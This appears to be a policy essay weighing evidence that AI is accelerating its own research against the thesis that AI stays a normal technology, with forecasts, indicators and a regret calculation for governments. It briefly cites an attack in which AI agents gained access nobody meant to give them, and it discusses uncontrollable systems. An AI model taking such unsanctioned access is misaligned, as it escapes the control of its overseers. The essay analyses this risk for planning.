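The word "bounded" is also a problem because, on Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, AI could be a normal technology without its abilities reaching any limit. Sullivan and Feldman leave out a world in which models become extraordinary but the economy changes slowly. A new model counts against the normal-technology thesis only if it spreads unusually fast or brings the recursive self-improvement that Narayanan and Kapoor allow as an exception. But a reader who sorted the evidence by Sullivan and Feldman's first question alone would count every impressive new model as evidence for superintelligence and against the thesis.

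### The evidence that AI is speeding up its own development

The most direct evidence comes from METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, which spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was helping Anthropic's researchers. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news article, summarises the results. METR combined Anthropic's scores on many tests into one index and found that it had risen by roughly 29 points a year since October 2025, about 1.9 times the earlier rate of 15. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

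METR also guessed, with much uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026. If so, AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the study, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

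Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, offers a rival interpretation. On Epoch AI's public capabilities index, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025. Neither company has sped up twice. Anthropic may have got the same one-off gain as OpenAI from training models to reason, but a year later, in which case AI need not have caused the jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) also attributed the acceleration it found in three of four measures to reasoning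 models. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, which is a reason to trust its judgment somewhat more. A second acceleration at either company would be hard to explain as a delayed gain from reasoning.

A second line of evidence concerns pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, lists the pretraining loss of the company's models, a measure of how badly they predict text they have not seen, in this case OpenAI's own computer code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 listed models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual,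 the number of equally likely words the model is in effect choosing between shrank by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and 14 per cent a year in the second.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, two years of ordinary human research paid off at once, and the company then used computing power that it had been unable to exploit. The flat stretch before 2026 fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz himself doubts this.

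Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a research note that METR published on 5 December, reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a jump in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra text to think, so they can improve on tests while their loss barely changes. METR also puts the acceleration in loss at four to ten times, depending on how it draws the trend lines. Anthropic's loss, which the company published on 4 December, seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

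The third piece of evidence is a test of research skill, *TasteVal* (Sherburn 2026), which gave 20 AI models eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate AI coder ran them, and the model drew conclusions and designed the next ones, until it had used 40 hours on an H100 chip or 120 hours of real time. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same and kept the best attempt at each problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did as well as the experts while using computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, at about a thirtieth of the cost. That measure of efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

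This matters because computing power limits how many experiments a laboratory can run. A model that needs half as many experiments to reach the same result in effect doubles the laboratory's chips. But the true figure for Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 4.4. The quality of the models' final results doubled every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Sherburn also gave the models their problems, so the test does not show whether they can tell which problems are worth working on.

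### How forecasts moved in November

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts soon after METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define its arrival as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat the top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

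Their methods give different dates for the arrival of the superhuman researcher. Extending the recent trend in research skill gives the second half of 2027, and extending AI company staff's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 once they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate.

This was a sudden change. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of AI speeding up progress as much as METR reported was less than 4 per cent. One study moved the forecast this far, so it could move back if nostalgebraist turns out to be right about that study.

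Lifland and Kokotajlo's record suggests that they tend to predict progress too early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found in February that progress on their scenario's numerical predictions was running at about 65 per cent of the pace they had expected. They later raised this to about 75 per cent, at which two years of predicted progress would take two years and eight months. A delay of months would not help a government much if its plans run for twenty years.

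Other forecasts are later. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, built a simpler model in February that predicted 99 per cent automation of AI research in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of AI companies expect superintelligence within three to five years if the gains from larger models and more data continue.

### The evidence that AI is still normal

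In November, METR updated its best-known measure, which compares AI models by how long a person would need for the hardest tasks each model can complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that take people much longer and tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

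Companies train models by rewarding them for correct answers, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. A computer can't check whether a research topic was a good choice, and it may take years to find out. Much of the work in ministries, hospitals and armies is similarly hard to check. Even in programming, METR found in March, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed their projects' automatic tests.

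The economy and its institutions have also changed slowly, with American output per hour up only 2.1 per cent in a year, but this is weak evidence about which camp is right. Both would expect slow productivity growth in 2026, since even in the AI Futures Project's forecasts, AI transforms the laboratories that build it before it transforms the rest of the economy. The judgment results are better evidence, because research at AI companies also needs judgment.

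### The debate over the thesis

Narayanan defended the thesis in October on The Ezra Klein Show, in an episode titled *Intelligence Isn't Power*. The title sums up an argument from his original essay with Kapoor. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and point out that knowledge, tools and institutions have made people far more powerful than they were thousands of years ago, although their brains are much the same. A very intelligent AI system would therefore gain power only as far as people connected it to money, machines and authority, and people can decide how far to do that.

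The Hugging Face attack is a difficult case for this argument because the agents gained access that nobody meant to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the agents got it because of OpenAI's poor security. That answer is reasonable, but it means the thesis depends on companies and governments being careful.

Some critics say the thesis has become a truism. If electricity and the internet count as normal, and AI can be normal no matter how fast models improve, then it is hard to think of anything short of catastrophe that would be evidence against the thesis.

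The criticism applies more to the slogan than to the original essay, which makes predictions that could prove false. It predicts that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, which anyone can check in public forecasting tournaments. It also predicts that the economic effects will take decades, but "decades" is too vague for a government to plan around. If AI doubled the growth rate of American productivity within eight years, one side would call it a fast revolution and the other would point out that computers took 25 years and AI research began in the 1950s. A planner should write down in advance which result would count as a failure, and by what date.

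### Indicators

The readings below come from the sources and productivity figures discussed above. The thresholds are examples, and a planner could reasonably choose others.

| Indicator | Latest reading | What would count against AI staying normal |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress at a leading laboratory, compared with its own past | About 1.9 times at Anthropic, October 2026 | 3 times or more at two laboratories by the end of 2027 |
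| Fall in pretraining loss | 0.156 a year at OpenAI since February 2026 | The same pace or faster throughout 2027 |
| Efficiency at designing experiments | 2.3 times the best experts, October 2026 | About 37 times by October 2027, with final results also improving faster |
| Research judgment | None of the AI-designed tests useful, November 2026 | METR's staff find half of them useful by the end of 2027 |
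| American output per hour | Up 2.1 per cent in a year, third quarter of 2026 | Growth above 4 per cent for two years in a row |
| Time that hospitals and government offices need to put a new model into regular use | Nobody has measured it | Less than a year |

The figure of 37 follows from the current trend, since a quantity that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year. The threshold for loss tests gw's explanation. Two years of delayed research can produce a gain only once, so if loss kept falling at the same pace for another year, the fall would need a different cause. The productivity threshold is well above the nearly 3 per cent that American productivity growth reached during the computer boom.

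The first four indicators could give early warning, while the last two would mostly confirm what had already happened. Even if productivity growth jumped in January 2027, the two-year period would not end until the end of 2028, by which time the AI Futures Project thinks AI may already outperform experts at nearly everything. Governments that watch only the economic statistics they are used to would be the last to notice.

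The early indicators depend on what AI companies choose to publish. Pachocki proposes that laboratories agree on common limits based on loss and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's curve and listing the drawbacks. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. According to Techkoll, Kaplan says this stage has greatly increased capability with almost no change in loss. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still build a much more capable model. Governments need several measures and a legal right to see them unredacted.

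A planner should also test whether AI is decisive. That half of the assumption would look weak if the countries that use AI most grew no faster than similar countries, or if the gap between the American and Chinese rates of use closed within a few years of opening. AI would then be worth adopting for the same reason as better roads, and planners would have no reason to treat its adoption as a race.

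### A calculation of regret

A government rarely knows which world it is in, so it can compare policies by how badly each would turn out if its guess were wrong. A policy's regret is the difference between its result and the best result any policy could have had in the same world.

Suppose a government has three options. A frontier-first policy puts nearly all its money, chips and political effort into having the best models. A diffusion-first policy puts them into adoption, skills and electricity. A mixed policy divides them between the two. The payoffs in this table are invented, and only their relative size matters.

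| Policy | Superintelligence comes soon | AI stays normal | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-first | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Diffusion-first | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Mixed | 7 | 6 | 3 |

If AI stays normal, the best policy is diffusion-first, which scores 8, and a government that chose frontier-first scores 5 less. If superintelligence comes soon, a government that chose diffusion-first scores 2, which is 8 less than the 10 it could have had. The mixed policy is never the best choice in hindsight, but it never scores more than 3 below the best policy.

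A government willing to estimate the chance of superintelligence, p, can compare the policies by their average payoffs, which are 3 + 7p for frontier-first, 8 − 6p for diffusion-first and 6 + p for the mixed policy. The mixed policy beats diffusion-first when p is above two-sevenths, or about 29 per cent, and beats frontier-first when p is below 50 per cent, so it has the highest average payoff between those two values.

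Current forecasts fall on both sides of these limits. The AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI that beats experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to superintelligence but not the same. A planner who ignored the difference would choose the mixed policy at the lower end of the range and frontier-first at the upper end. If Kwa's date of about 2032 is a middle estimate, the chance of near-complete automation before 2030 is under half, which also points to the mixed policy or to diffusion-first. Someone persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor might say 10 per cent and choose diffusion-first. Averaging that with a 50 per cent estimate gives 30 per cent, just inside the range for the mixed policy.

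Whether the right number is 27 or 31 per cent matters little, because the two policies have almost the same average payoff close to a limit. At 25 per cent, for example, diffusion-first is worth 6.5 and the mixed policy 6.25.

The payoffs matter more, as we can see by changing them one at a time:

| Change to the payoffs | When the mixed policy has the highest average | Smallest largest regret |
|---|---|---|
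| None | p between 29 and 50 per cent | Mixed, 3 |
| Mixed policy worth 5, not 7, if superintelligence comes | Never | Mixed and frontier-first, 5 each |
| Diffusion-first worth 5, not 2, if superintelligence comes | Never; at 50 per cent all three are equal | Mixed, 3 |
| All superintelligence payoffs ten times as large | p between 4 and 9 per cent | Frontier-first, 5 |
| Frontier-first worth 4, not 10, if superintelligence comes | p above 29 per cent | Mixed, 2 |

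In the second row, a half-hearted effort at the frontier is nearly useless because only the leader gains anything. People who believe in a decisive strategic advantage tend to see the world this way. They may also think that the stakes are far higher than 10, as in the fourth row, where a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence is enough to make frontier-first the best choice. People can therefore agree on the probabilities and still recommend opposite strategies.

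The last row may be the most realistic. Lifland and colleagues expect superintelligence soon, but they want companies to pause or slow down, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on course to make a superhuman researcher safe. They also think China could probably steal the method for training one, and perhaps the model itself. If they are right, being first is worth much less than 10, and on these payoffs a government has no reason to choose frontier-first at any probability.

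The calculation also leaves out the policy they prefer, an agreement to slow frontier AI development. A planner could add it as a fourth row, but its payoff depends on whether China would agree, and the example has no column for that. Sullivan and Feldman do consider such an agreement in their World One, but expect it to be fragile because neither side could easily check that the other was keeping it.

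### What should trigger a change of plan

A planner should update on evidence according to how much more likely it is under one theory than the other. Suppose a planner starts with a 20 per cent chance of superintelligence soon, or odds of one to four. If METR's findings at Anthropic are twice as likely if superintelligence is near as if it is not, the odds become two to four and the chance rises to 33 per cent. On the original payoffs, the planner should then move from diffusion-first to the mixed policy. If nostalgebraist's explanation of why Anthropic's scores went up is so plausible that the findings are only 1.2 times as likely, the chance rises to 23 per cent and the policy stays the same.

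If a predicted event doesn't happen, that is evidence too. Suppose another planner thinks superintelligence is 40 per cent likely to come soon, and that if it is coming, a superhuman AI researcher has a 60 per cent chance of appearing by the end of 2027. If none has appeared by then, the planner should lower the 40 per cent to about 21 per cent, and diffusion-first becomes the better policy. The planner should write down the expected date now, because many people will be tempted to postpone it by a year and keep their probability unchanged.

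Any one indicator could cross its threshold for an innocent reason, so a single crossing calls for a closer look. A government with a diffusion-first policy would have good grounds to move to a mixed policy if two of the first four indicators crossed their thresholds within six months and an outside evaluator with full access attributed most of the change to AI. It should move back if loss returned to its old slow decline and research judgment had not improved by the end of 2027.

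Sullivan and Feldman want the intelligence agencies to track how fast the frontier advances, how fast rivals copy new capabilities, and how Chinese investment changes, and to revise the odds of each of the eight worlds accordingly. They also want the government to have a plan ready for each world. Planners should review the odds and plans at least quarterly, because the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates by a year or more in less than three months.

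### Which commitments a government can reverse

| Commitment | Can the government undo it? | Value if the guess was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New power stations and grids | Hardly, once it has built them | High, because factories and homes use electricity too |
| Training engineers | It can stop, but graduates keep their skills | High unless AI replaces them |
| Export controls on chip-making machines | Yes, at any time | Moderate, though customers may have found other suppliers |
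| Sales of finished chips to rivals | It can stop future sales only | Low if superintelligence is near, since rivals keep the chips |
| A crash programme to build AGI | It can cancel the programme but not the rival's reaction | Low if AI stays normal |
| Letting companies publish frontier models | Never for models already published | Dangerous if the models turn out to be very capable |

When probabilities are uncertain, a government can gain time by taking reversible steps first. It can restrict a model for six months and then allow its publication, but it cannot withdraw a model once it is published. This is a reason to delay releasing the most capable models, even for a planner who thinks AI will probably stay normal, as long as the delay is short and defenders can use the models in the meantime.

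A rival's reaction is the easiest of these to overlook. Sullivan and Feldman note that China's decision to race depends partly on how Beijing judges the pace of AI progress. Beijing would infer from an American crash programme that Washington considered superintelligence close. The United States might then end up in World Five or World One because it had prepared for World One, and cancelling the programme a few years later would not restore the earlier situation.

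Some preparations cost little and matter a great deal if the assumption is wrong. They include protecting model weights from theft, giving an outside evaluator access to the laboratories, and drafting the legal powers a government would need to slow a training run. Sullivan and Feldman recommend preparing for World One even if it is unlikely, because the United States is most exposed there.

### What each mistake costs

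If a government plans for normal AI and superintelligence arrives instead, the mistake could be irreversible. Its companies might train a system nobody can control, or a rival might steal one, before any agency has the authority or staff to respond. A country that had spent the previous decade adopting AI would be worse off in one respect, because it would have connected more of its hospitals, banks and weapons to AI.

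A government that plans for superintelligence and gets normal AI loses more slowly. It has spent heavily on training models that rivals could copy within months and strained its alliances over chips, while its firms have been slow to reorganise. If this cost half a percentage point of growth a year for ten years, the economy would end up about 5 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been. That is a serious loss in a long competition, but a new government could change course and recover some of it. The payoffs also leave out the danger that a state that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive lead might sabotage the rival's data centres, or go to war, over something that was never going to happen.

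The least costly mistake is to think AI is decisive when it actually helps every country equally. Money spent on training workers and improving the electricity grid still makes the country richer, even if its rivals become richer at the same rate. Measures that make sense only against a rival, such as refusing to sell chips to a willing buyer, are wasted.
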